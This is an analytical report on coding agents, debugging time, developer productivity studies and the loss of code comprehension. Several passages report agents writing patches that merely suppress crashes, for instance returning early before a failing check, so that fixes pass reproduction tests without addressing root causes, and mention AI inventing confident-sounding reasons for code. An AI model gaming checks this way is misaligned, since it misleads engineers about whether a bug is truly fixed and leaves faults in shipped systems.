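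Agents can also stop a failure without finding its root cause. *RootSink* gives an example from pjsip, a library for internet calls, in which part of a network message includes its own length. Suppose 20 bytes of the message remain and the stated length is 18. The program checks that 18 is less than 20 and continues, but 4 of the 20 bytes are a header, so only 16 bytes of content are left. When the program later copies 18 bytes, it reads 2 too many and crashes. An agent could stop the crash by adding a check just before the copy, but the original check would still be wrong, and any other code that relied on it could fail.

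The usual test of a crash repair is to rerun the program with the input that crashed it. *PatchBench* (2026) warns that a patch can pass this test by merely suppressing the crash. It reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in an older benchmark graded this way. For bugs that need fixing somewhere other than where the program crashes, Sijwali and colleagues report that agents looked 1.83 times as successful on this test as on stricter ones. At that ratio, an agent that really solved 40% of such bugs would appear to solve about 73%.

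*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) found similar patches for crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Some of the agents' patches made a function return early, before the program reached the check that had been failing. When Barisione let Claude Code run GDB, it likewise started with a patch that stopped the program from saving any address that looked temporary, without explaining how a temporary address had got there.

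A patch that hides a symptom can lead to a long series of patches. In one of the conversations Bavota's team studied, ChatGPT treated stress marks within words as punctuation and so split the words in two. It then adjusted the spacing, punctuation and word matching, but never stopped splitting the words. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees had at some point abandoned an AI-generated solution because they couldn't make it work.

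Agents can sometimes trace a failure past its symptoms to its cause. *KernelDiag* (2026) describes an agent that traced a Linux crash to the system opening a damaged disk without checking it properly. But an agent can also give a correct answer with a poor explanation, which could lead an engineer to repair the wrong thing. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) cites a test on systems of many connected services, in which 76% of agents named a service that was at fault but only 61.5% followed a verified path from the fault to the failure.

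### When nobody knows the reasons

An engineer has to know what code is supposed to do before fixing it. For example, code that discounts each expensive item could be a mistake or a promotion the shop wanted. The programmer who wrote it could probably say which. Zilberfeld (2026), in *How to Debug AI-Generated Code (and Code You Didn’t Write)*, points out that with AI-generated code there is nobody to ask, because "the prompt is gone, and the intent is gone".

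The poll options that Copilot sorted alphabetically present a similar problem. An engineer who didn't know the code might wonder whether another part of the program relied on that order. A strange line in human-written code often has a reason, such as an old customer's request. The engineer has to investigate strange lines in AI-generated code just as carefully, even though there may be no reason for them.

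Duplicated code makes debugging take longer. Half of Bavota's interviewees complained about duplication, and DAPLab describes an agent that copied the same connection code into two functions instead of having them share it. If that code has a bug, fixing one copy leaves the other broken. A programmer who made the copies by hand might remember the second one, but an engineer new to the code may not know to look for it.

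Teams also lose their understanding of human-written code, usually as people forget or leave. Zilberfeld describes inheriting code from a colleague who had left months earlier. But nobody may have understood a piece of AI-generated code even on the day it shipped. Companies could preserve some of the reasons behind the code by saving prompts and records of the agent's work. Zilberfeld's argument is convincing, but he bases it on experience and doesn't measure how much longer the debugging takes.

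### The bugs that are left

Williamson acknowledged to Deslandes that agents now handle many of the shallow bugs themselves. The bugs that reach people will therefore be harder on average, even if no individual bug has become harder.

Suppose a team has 100 bugs in a month. Eighty are simple and take half an hour each, while 20 are hard and take six hours each.

| Situation | Simple bugs left for people | Hard bugs left for people | Total hours | Average hours per bug |
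|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 80 | 20 | 160 | 1.6 |
| Agents fix 70 simple bugs | 10 | 20 | 125 | 4.2 |
| Agents fix 70 simple bugs, but there are 50% more hard ones | 10 | 30 | 185 | 4.6 |

In the second row, engineers could correctly report that the typical bug takes more than twice as long as before, even though the team spends 35 fewer hours on debugging. The saving would disappear if the number of hard bugs rose by about 30%, which could easily happen at a company that uses agents to produce several times as much code. A company with an old, complex codebase would probably start with a larger share of hard bugs, so it would gain less from agents that fix the simple ones.

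Which bugs count as hard is also changing. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a DeepSeek model from December 2025 completed 43 of the 100 tasks, and one from September 2026 completed 64. Newer agents may well solve problems like the Redis settings, where the answer is in the code. They will have more trouble with a crash that nobody can reproduce, or a strange discount when nobody remembers what the shop wanted.

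## Do coding agents still save time once debugging is counted?

Coding agents probably save many developers time even after debugging is counted, but far less than their coding speed suggests. Microsoft engineers who started using agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The evidence is weaker for large, old codebases like those of Undo's respondents, and developers' own estimates of the time they save are unreliable.

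### How much extra debugging would cancel the saving?

In Undo's survey, engineers spent 9.8 hours a week producing code and 16.9 hours debugging. If a coding agent halved the time spent producing code, it would save 4.9 of the combined 26.7 hours, or 18%. That saving would disappear if the agent's code needed 29% more debugging (4.9 ÷ 16.9), or about an hour more each working day.

| Cut in coding time | Hours saved a week | Rise in debugging that cancels the saving |
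|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 14% |
| 50% | 4.9 | 29% |
| 75% | 7.4 | 43% |
| 100% | 9.8 | 58% |

These break-even points depend heavily on how engineers divided their time before they had agents, which nobody recorded. If they used to spend 15 hours coding and 12 debugging, debugging time would have to rise by 63% to cancel the saving from halving their coding time. If Williamson was right in 2025 that debugging takes four times as long as typing in code, a rise of 12.5% would be enough.

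Agents can still save time even if engineers spend more hours a week debugging. Suppose agents halve the coding time for each feature and leave its debugging time unchanged. Engineers who still spend 26.7 hours a week coding and debugging would finish 22% more features, with 6 hours of coding and 20.7 hours of debugging. Their debugging time would rise by 22% and be more than three times their coding time, although each feature would take 18% less time. Undo's finding that engineers debug more than they code is therefore compatible with a real saving.

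The saving also looks smaller as a share of the whole job. In a 40-hour week, 4.9 hours is 12%. If coding takes 16% of developers' time, as Atlassian reports, halving it would save 8%.

### METR's trials

The best way to find out whether debugging cancels the time saved is to time whole tasks with and without AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. Each developer took tasks from their own to-do list, broke them into pieces of an hour or two, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each of the 246 tasks, so harder tasks were equally likely to end up in either group.

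In a trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Forecasts of the speed-up before the trial had ranged from 24% to 40%, according to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

These developers were working on projects they knew very well, so AI could add little to what they already knew about the code. The trial also ended in June 2025, around what Williamson considers the turning point for AI coding. It is now mainly useful as evidence that developers can misjudge whether AI is saving them time.

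METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 codebases.

| Developers | Tools from | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original 16 | August 2025 onwards | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
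| 47 new developers | August 2025 onwards | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later results leave open whether AI saved any time, since both intervals include zero. But METR thinks they probably understate the saving, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

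Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Seven take four hours with or without AI, and three take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. AI would cut the total from 88 hours to 34, a saving of 61%. If the developer submits only the seven four-hour tasks, the trial will find no saving.

METR concluded in February 2026 that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but that the trial provided only very weak evidence of how much.

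METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For questions about the value of the work, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times. The two measures differ partly because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of 20, but that doesn't save 19 hours if they would never have built it by hand.

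Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The people and questions were different, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But METR also examined seven respondents who claimed gains of at least tenfold. Only two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

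Researchers face the same difficulty when they use finished work to estimate the time saved. Epoch AI, a research group, asked AI models to judge how long engineers would have taken to produce their AI-assisted work without AI. It treats the estimated saving as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

### Surveys of time saved and time lost

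The share of developers who told Atlassian that AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026. It is more likely that the 2025 figure was too high, or that the two surveys aren't comparable, than that agents became much less useful in a year when the models improved a lot.

Another measurement, from a quarterly report by the analytics company DX, supports the lower figure. The average saving was 3.9 hours a week. If 68% of developers saved at least ten hours, the average would be at least 6.8 hours, even if everyone else saved nothing. If 26% did, the minimum would be 2.6 hours, which is compatible with DX's average.

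Atlassian's series had also jumped the year before. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that only 38% of developers saved any time in 2024. A year later, nearly twice that share reported saving more than ten hours. Such large swings in both directions look more like changes in who answered, or in how they interpreted the question, than changes in working habits, though habits can change quickly.

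Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) describes the 68% both as saving "more than 10 hours" and as saving "10+ hours". People often give round numbers like ten when they are guessing, so the result could depend on whether a survey counts those who say exactly ten. The 2025 figure also covered all uses of generative AI, with large gains in tasks other than coding. A fall in the total could come from smaller savings on paperwork or searching for information, without any change in coding.

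Developers' expectations may have changed as well. To say how much time AI saves, they have to imagine doing the same work without it, which gets harder the longer they use it. *InfoQ* reports that only 28% of developers in the 2026 survey noticed much less friction in their work than before AI. But the headline of *'Speeding up coding alone won't translate into business outcomes'* (Harris, 2026) describes developers in the same survey as shipping software "at record pace", so the fall in reported savings didn't mean output was falling.

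Other surveys describe where some of the time goes. Harness' *AI Productivity Is Up. The Way We Measure It Is Falling Behind* is based on a survey of 700 engineering practitioners and managers at large companies in five countries. Of the managers, 81% said code review took more time after they introduced AI. Just over half of the developers named reviewing AI-generated code for accuracy as a main source of friction, and almost as many named fixing its subtle bugs.

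The 81% figure doesn't show how much review time increased, or whether each change took longer to review. A team that reviews 40 changes a week at 30 minutes each spends 20 hours on review. If agents double the number of changes, review will take 40 hours, even though each change still takes 30 minutes. Review time could therefore rise whether agents help a great deal or produce bad code.

Harness also reports that AI-related work that metrics don't track takes up 31% of a developer's day, or about two and a half hours out of eight. It suggests weighing this overhead against any reported productivity gain, such as 20%. That makes sense if the 20% refers only to faster coding. If it means that developers finish 20% more work in a week, the figure already accounts for the overhead, and subtracting it would count it twice.

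*AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar problem from a JetBrains survey. Teams that use AI said that the volume of generated changes slows their reviews and makes reliability hard to assess, and they also mentioned debugging the faults that AI introduces. Nearly half of the organisations surveyed use AI somewhere in building, testing and releasing software, but only 8% run it directly within a build or test. For most of them, AI has so far increased the number of changes more than it has automated the checks that each change has to pass.

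### Gains in field experiments and company records

Records of finished work don't depend on developers' guesses. The largest randomised evidence comes from three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that the developers completed 26% more tasks with AI. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) attributes most of the gain to junior developers and reports little or no gain for senior developers who knew their codebase. That fits METR's first trial, but the trial and the field experiments both tested older tools, and the field experiments gave developers autocomplete rather than an agent.

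The best evidence on current agents comes from a Microsoft study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). It covered engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026, and used the records of engineers who never used either to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools. Between 5 January and 29 April, the adopters merged 24% more than this estimate (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

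All these engineers already had AI autocomplete, chat and an agent in their editors, so the 24% gain is on top of whatever those tools had provided. It lasted all four months, whereas the gains in the earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor disappeared after two. The estimate was 29% for February and 20% for March and April, a difference small enough to be chance.

Microsoft didn't randomly assign engineers to use the agents, so engineers may have started using them just as they began a busy stretch of coding, which would have raised their output anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked their method by pretending the agents had arrived in October 2025, and found no gain from that date, as they should have. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. They found that Copilot CLI users gained about twice as much as Claude Code users, and they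 don't have a good explanation for the difference.

The number of merged pull requests is indirect evidence about debugging, because time spent fixing an agent's code leaves an engineer less time for the next change. If debugging had cancelled the saving, the adopters shouldn't have been able to keep merging more pull requests for four months. But bug fixes are pull requests too. A team that goes from 100 features and 20 fixes to 105 features and 45 fixes merges 25% more pull requests but builds only 5% more features.

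He and colleagues can partly rule this out at the company whose chief technology officer told engineers to double their output. They used pull request titles to sort the changes by type and estimated that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer merged or proposed 2.1 times as many features as before. The even larger rise in bug fixes therefore didn't crowd out new work. The titles don't show how useful the extra features were.

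The estimated gain depends on the method. He and colleagues found that total pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, but by a factor of 1.46 when they compared AI users only with coworkers in the same month. With another method, the average effect of adopting AI was only about 14%. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive developers use AI more.

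Some of the extra output could have come from longer hours, a trend that Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes. At He's company, developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The extra days account for at most a fifth of the extra output.

The code's age seems to matter more than the developer's experience. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022. In older ones the gain was 12%, which could be chance. Junior, senior and staff engineers had similar gains. At Microsoft, too, mid-level engineers merged about 21% more in weeks when they used agents on three days, so the benefit is no longer confined to beginners. For a company like those in Undo's survey, with a complex codebase that may be decades old, 12% is probably a better guide than 44%.

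### Why faster coding may not mean faster releases

In Undo's survey, 79% of leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI, and CircleCI's records show that work in progress grew much more than changes reaching the main branch. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how the gain shrinks between those stages. The study covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compares each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

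| After adopting | Lines of code | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% more | 10% more |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | 741% more | 20% more |

Developers who adopted agents that work alongside them also opened 65% more pull requests. The study's best-known comparison is between a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases, but only the commits figure includes agents that work on their own. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

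Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is zero, extra code is useless without extra reviewing. The higher it is, the more a team can make up for scarce reviewers by writing more code. They estimate it at 0.25, which is close to zero, so extra code does little without extra reviewing.

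As an illustration, if code and human effort have equal weight and both start at 1, the standard formula for a stage's output with an elasticity of 0.25 is (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3). If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, quadrupling it raises output by 25%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. A small increase in reviewers' time would soon raise output more than a much faster agent would.

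The study covers mostly public projects and leaves out software that companies build for their own use. A count of releases, like Undo's question about release cycles, doesn't measure how much each release contains. More releases don't necessarily help anyone, either. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps but no increase in how much people used them.

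A change can seem faster to its author and still take longer to reach customers. The hours below are invented and count only working time.

| Stage | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 8 hours | 3 hours |
| Author's testing and debugging | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Waiting for a reviewer | 20 hours | 30 hours |
| Review and revisions | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Waiting for the next release | 40 hours | 40 hours |
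| Total | 74 hours | 82 hours |

The developer will probably remember that writing the code took 63% less time, but the whole task, including the extra debugging, took 25% less (9 hours instead of 12). The customer waited 11% longer because reviewers had a longer queue. At He's company, AI-authored pull requests similarly took about 22% longer from first commit to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author. The number of pull requests there had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only 50%.

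People who use coding agents may also overlook the time their colleagues lose. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a company survey that asked employees how many hours they had saved or lost in the past week by using their own coding agent, but not how long they had spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. If a user saves three hours and a reviewer loses two, the user can honestly report saving three, although the company gains only one. Employees did notice some of their own lost time. Of the 67 who described what had caused it, 49% mentioned wrong or poor output, which often looked plausible, and 18% mentioned checking output.

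### How a team could measure the difference

Many companies lack the data to tell whether coding agents save time once debugging is counted. In GitKraken's *The State of AI In Engineering* (2026), 39% of organisations had no way to measure AI's effect, and another 33% relied on what developers told them.

A team can measure release speed by timing each feature from when somebody starts work on it until customers can use it, then comparing the median from month to month. Timing should start at the request. Many tools start at the first commit, but a developer may spend a day explaining the task and rejecting bad attempts before the agent commits anything.

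The team also needs to divide its total hours by the number of features it releases, because release speed alone doesn't show whether agents save work. Ten engineers who together work 1,600 hours a month and release 20 features spend 80 hours on each. If they release 24 similar features in the same hours after adopting agents, they spend about 67 hours on each, or 17% less. The total includes reviews, meetings and repairs to earlier features, so nobody has to decide which hours count as debugging. Bug fixes shouldn't count as features, because a team could then lower its hours per feature by shipping faults and repairing them.

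A few months may be too short, because some faults surface long after release. The team could also have improved for other reasons, such as an easier set of features. To account for such differences, a company with 20 similar teams could randomly choose ten to get a new agent first, then compare the change in hours per feature between the two groups. METR's experience suggests that developers will resist giving up AI, so the other ten teams should keep the tools they already have.

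## Do developers understand less of the code they ship?

Developers tend to understand code less well when AI writes it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) found in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* that people took about 28% longer to find each bug in code they had produced with a chatbot than in code they had written by hand. Finding a bug in the chatbot code still took them less than half as long as finding one in code they had never seen. Many engineers and managers worry about a similar loss at work, but their reports don't measure its size.

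### What it means to understand code

An engineer who understands a piece of code can predict what it will do, explain why it works that way, and change it without breaking something else. It's possible to have one of these abilities without the others. In the earlier shopping example, any engineer who reads the agent's code can predict the price of a basket. But the engineer can't tell that the code is wrong without knowing that the shop wanted 10% off whole orders over $40, and can't change it safely without knowing which other programs use the price.

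The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought this knowledge mattered more than the code. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he concluded that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build "theories" of how a program solves a problem. *Programming as Theory Building: A Summary* says Naur took the idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, a person with a theory can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

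On this view, the theory is in the programmers' minds, and the code and its documentation record only part of it. A comment in the shop's code could explain that the discount applies to whole orders, but it couldn't answer every later question, such as whether gift cards count towards the $40. *Peter Naur*, a page of notes on the essay, quotes Naur on the "decay" of programs that people modify "without a proper grasp" of them.

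Every large company runs some code that its engineers don't understand, and some of this comprehension gap is harmless. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares what a team understands with what its current or future work requires. A team can safely forget how a function works if nobody will ever have to change it, but someone will need to understand the function that calculates tax when the tax rules change.

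### Learning a new library with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial for Anthropic that tested whether AI affects how much developers learn from a task. The 52 participants used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and a function that could handle missing records. Half could use a chatbot that saw their code and could write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

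The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. Anthropic describes this as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about 25%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or 15.4 percentage points, although it also calls this 17%. The gap is large on either figure. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about 77% of the people who coded by hand. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

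The groups with and without AI differed most on debugging questions and least on questions about reading code. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think taught them to debug. Engineers need this skill when an agent's code fails and the agent can't fix it.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted 24 of them by how they used the chatbot.

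| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
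| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the chatbot. Curious developers may both ask more questions and learn more, so the table doesn't show that the others would have scored as well if they had asked for explanations.

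Tom Smykowski, a critic quoted by InfoQ (2026), argues that the trial shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. The criticism is fair, because an engineer who has used a library for ten years has much less to learn from each task. The trial also used an old model, GPT-4o, and gave the quiz straight after the task. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more, because people using agents spend less time working out what to ask.

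*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those linked to teams in two elite competitions. But people who were already losing interest may have used AI more, so AI may not have caused all of the difference.

Wider research has found that AI can both help and hinder learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 211 people in which access to AI raised their scores on a later test without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were mostly among people who asked the AI for explanations. The paper also describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI improved performance at first but lowered it once people had to work alone. Those losses were mostly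 among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

### Finding bugs in one's own code

Oertel and colleagues tested how well people understand their own programs, rather than how well they learn a library. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java code by hand, produced another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers then planted bugs in both pieces of code and in a ready-made solution to the third task. They hadn't told participants in advance that they would have to find bugs.

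| | Written by hand | Produced with a chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to produce the code | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | None |
| Average time looking for bugs | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Planted bugs found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per bug found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming but added half a minute to bug hunting. At that rate, a developer would have to hunt for bugs in the same code about 20 times to lose the time saved. But participants missed 20% of the bugs in the code they had produced with the chatbot, compared with 11.5% in their own code, and a missed bug in a live system can easily take more than ten minutes to deal with.

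Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they recognised 59% of the bugs they found in their handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% for the chatbot's code. People forget details, so the advantage of having written the code might shrink after a few months. But each task involved only one function, and some participants expected the gap to grow with larger programs.

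Oertel and colleagues also cite two smaller experiments with less worrying results. In one, GitHub Copilot helped 15 people do more in an existing codebase but didn't improve their understanding of it. In the other, with 21 people, comprehension didn't differ much between those who used AI and those who didn't.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only general advice and examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

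The agent users built more accurate games in less time than the chatbot users, but did much worse on questions about their own code. The average agent user scored below at least 79% of the chatbot users, again assuming a bell curve. Agent users were worse at recognising their code and at explaining what parts of it were for. But they weren't clearly worse at predicting what would happen if a piece of code changed, which is essential for safe maintenance.

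The students then had to work without the agent to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Those who had used it earlier did about as well as the others. They started with better code, but their weaker understanding seems to have cancelled that advantage. A manager who looked only at the finished games could not have told that one group understood its code less well.

Agent users who accepted the changes to each file separately averaged 78% on the questions, while those who let changes through without pressing any button averaged 62%. Both averages were below the chatbot group's. The first group had also scored higher on a web programming quiz before they started, so careful review may not explain the whole difference.

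### What engineers and managers report

Augment Code, which sells coding agents, surveyed 218 engineering leaders for *The State of AI-Native Engineering in 2026* (2026). Of these, 119 (54.6%) were concerned about people losing their shared understanding of the codebase. The worry is common, but leaders could have read about the problem without seeing it in their own teams.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and leaders. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, though the other 74% would include anyone who was fairly confident. The question compares the two kinds of code, whereas Undo's estimate that 35% of AI-generated code ships before engineers fully understand it covers only AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the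 LeadDev survey.

In the survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly knew enough to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. Reviewers also skim human-written code, but they can usually ask its author about the parts they skipped.

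Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, has done much to popularize the term "cognitive debt" for this loss of shared understanding. The name comes from technical debt, the extra work that teams face later when they take shortcuts in their code. In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) describes a team with cognitive debt as one in which nobody can confidently explain how a system works or predict the impact of a change.

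Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) treats this debt as belonging to the whole team. Five engineers who each understand a fifth of a program can work well by asking each other questions. If the one who understands payments leaves, the team has a debt even though the other four know as much as before. In the blog post that popularised the term, Storey (2026) warned that the debt tends to appear as "a silent loss of shared theory" rather than as failed builds.

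Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 articles and other sources on the subject, mostly by people who work in software. One writer described how "a ten-minute fix" becomes "a four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody understands the system. Others described engineers who avoided parts of a program they no longer trusted, or who blamed messy code when the real problem was that nobody understood it.

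The review can't show how common these problems are, because Tavantzis and colleagues selected sources that discuss cognitive debt. The sources are also not fully independent. More of them appeared in March 2026, the month after Storey's post, than in any other month, and Storey co-wrote the review. The team did exclude articles that only repeated Storey's argument.

Engineers may also understand a system less well when agents handle its incidents. Suppose eight engineers share 40 incidents a year, so each deals with five. If an agent resolves 36 of the 40, each engineer will deal with one every two years, probably a hard one. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the four people who had AI find and fix their errors got the lowest quiz scores, which suggests that people learn a lot by fixing faults. But four people in one short session are weak evidence about what happens to on-call engineers over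 several years.

### Engineers have always maintained other people's code

Developers have long relied on libraries and copied code that they didn't fully understand, and no single person has ever needed to understand a whole system. Storey accepts this and doesn't consider cognitive debt new. Oertel's results also support the objection, since participants found bugs about twice as fast in code they had produced with a chatbot as in unseen code. An engineer who directs an agent may therefore understand the resulting code better than one who inherits a colleague's work, as is normal in a 30-year-old codebase.

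When people write code by hand, at least one person usually understands it at the time. Suppose that on a team of five engineers, the author of each part of a program has a 90% chance of understanding it well, and each of the other four has a 20% chance. If these chances are independent, about 4% of the parts have no one who understands them well (0.1 × 0.8⁴).

Suppose that using AI lowers the author's chance of understanding a part to 60%. About 16% of the parts would have nobody who understands them, four times as many as before. But the average engineer's understanding would fall only slightly, from 34% of the program to 28%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a team could lose its last expert on many parts of a program without any engineer feeling that they understand much less.

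Unlike a company's own AI-generated code, a popular library also has maintainers who can explain it and thousands of users who report its bugs. The objection is therefore strongest for code that someone inside or outside the company can still explain.

### Agents can explain code on request

An engineer can ask an agent about code at any hour, while most former colleagues are less available. Agents are most useful for explaining what code does, because they can read it. They often lack the information to explain why it was written that way, and one of the writers in Tavantzis's review warned that AI may "invent a confident-sounding reason". Agents can also be wrong about what existing code does, as they were in Wang and colleagues' tests. An engineer who already knows the system can catch such mistakes much more easily than a newcomer.

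It is also unclear how much people learn from these explanations. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who asked for them tended to score high, but in the web game experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain their code had the lowest average comprehension, at 64%, perhaps because they asked when they were already lost. Balepur and colleagues also gave all agent users a summary of each change, but these users as a group still did worse than the students who wrote their own code.

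Storey (2026) thinks AI could help teams understand their systems if teams use it deliberately. That seems right for ordinary maintenance, when an engineer has time to compare the AI's explanation with what the program does, but making that comparison is much harder during an outage.

### Strong checks may make understanding less important

Programmers rarely read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, and they don't need to. Some practitioners in Tavantzis's review argue similarly that they don't have to trust AI-generated code because they can check it against a specification. This works well when the specification is complete. To check a function that sorts numbers, for example, a program only has to confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input, in the right order. Detailed understanding also matters less for a prototype the team will soon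 throw away.

But a compiler starts from exact instructions, while an agent starts from a request in ordinary language and fills in the missing details. Somebody has to know what the shop's discount rule should be, for example, to write a good test for it. Strong checks therefore reduce the need to understand each line of code, but somebody still has to understand what the program is for.

Passing tests is also a poor measure of how well engineers understand their code. In Oertel's experiment, both the handwritten code and the chatbot's code had to pass the researchers' tests before the bug hunt, but participants did not understand the two equally well.

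### Why mission-critical systems are the hardest case

Systems such as trading platforms and payment networks are difficult on all three counts. The people who wrote the oldest parts have often left. If the code depends on assumptions that nobody wrote down, agents can't reliably explain them and tests may not cover them. When the system fails, engineers have little time to study it, and restoring the previous version won't recover payments already sent to the wrong accounts.

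These companies have some protection. Many have the resources to review code carefully, and developers at He's company gained little extra output from AI in older codebases, so such companies may be adding AI-generated code more slowly than others. The argument that the comprehension gap is most dangerous in large, old systems is convincing, but it rests on reasoning and on what leaders report, because the comprehension experiments tested people only on small programs.

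How much it is worth spending to understand code depends heavily on the cost of an outage. Suppose a company spends an extra hour understanding each of 1,000 changes a year, at $100 an hour, and this shortens one outage from four hours to ten minutes. The extra work would cost $100,000. It would save $2.3 million for a trading platform that loses $10,000 for every minute offline, but only $2,300 for a company whose internal tool costs it $10 a minute when offline.

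## What reduces the debugging and the failures?

A recording of a failing program can help a coding agent find the root cause of a difficult crash. It adds little for simple bugs, which current models can mostly find by reading the code. In the most relevant independent test, an agent repaired 89.5% of 200 security bugs with a full set of debugging tools, including replay, and 77% without a debugger. Small releases, staged rollouts and quick reversals limit the damage when code fails, though they don't improve the code. Review by a second AI model may help too, although agents are still much better at repairing faults that somebody has described than at finding faults themselves.

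### How time travel debugging works

A program that receives the same inputs in the same order does the same thing every time, and time travel debuggers rely on this. While the program runs, the recorder saves anything that could differ between runs, such as a customer's keystrokes, a message from another computer, or the order in which parts of the program ran. To replay the run, the debugger starts the program again and supplies the saved values at the same points. To step backwards, it returns to an earlier snapshot of the program and replays up to just before the current step.

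Replaying a recorded run is most useful for faults like the bank's, which appear only when two updates arrive at almost the same instant. Once such a fault has been recorded, it recurs in every replay.

In the GDB crash that Barisione investigated, an agent with a recording can start at the crash, where GDB tries to print to a bad address. It can then run backwards to the point where GDB saved that address, which leads to the logging code and the temporary object. An agent that only reads the source code has to infer what the program did.

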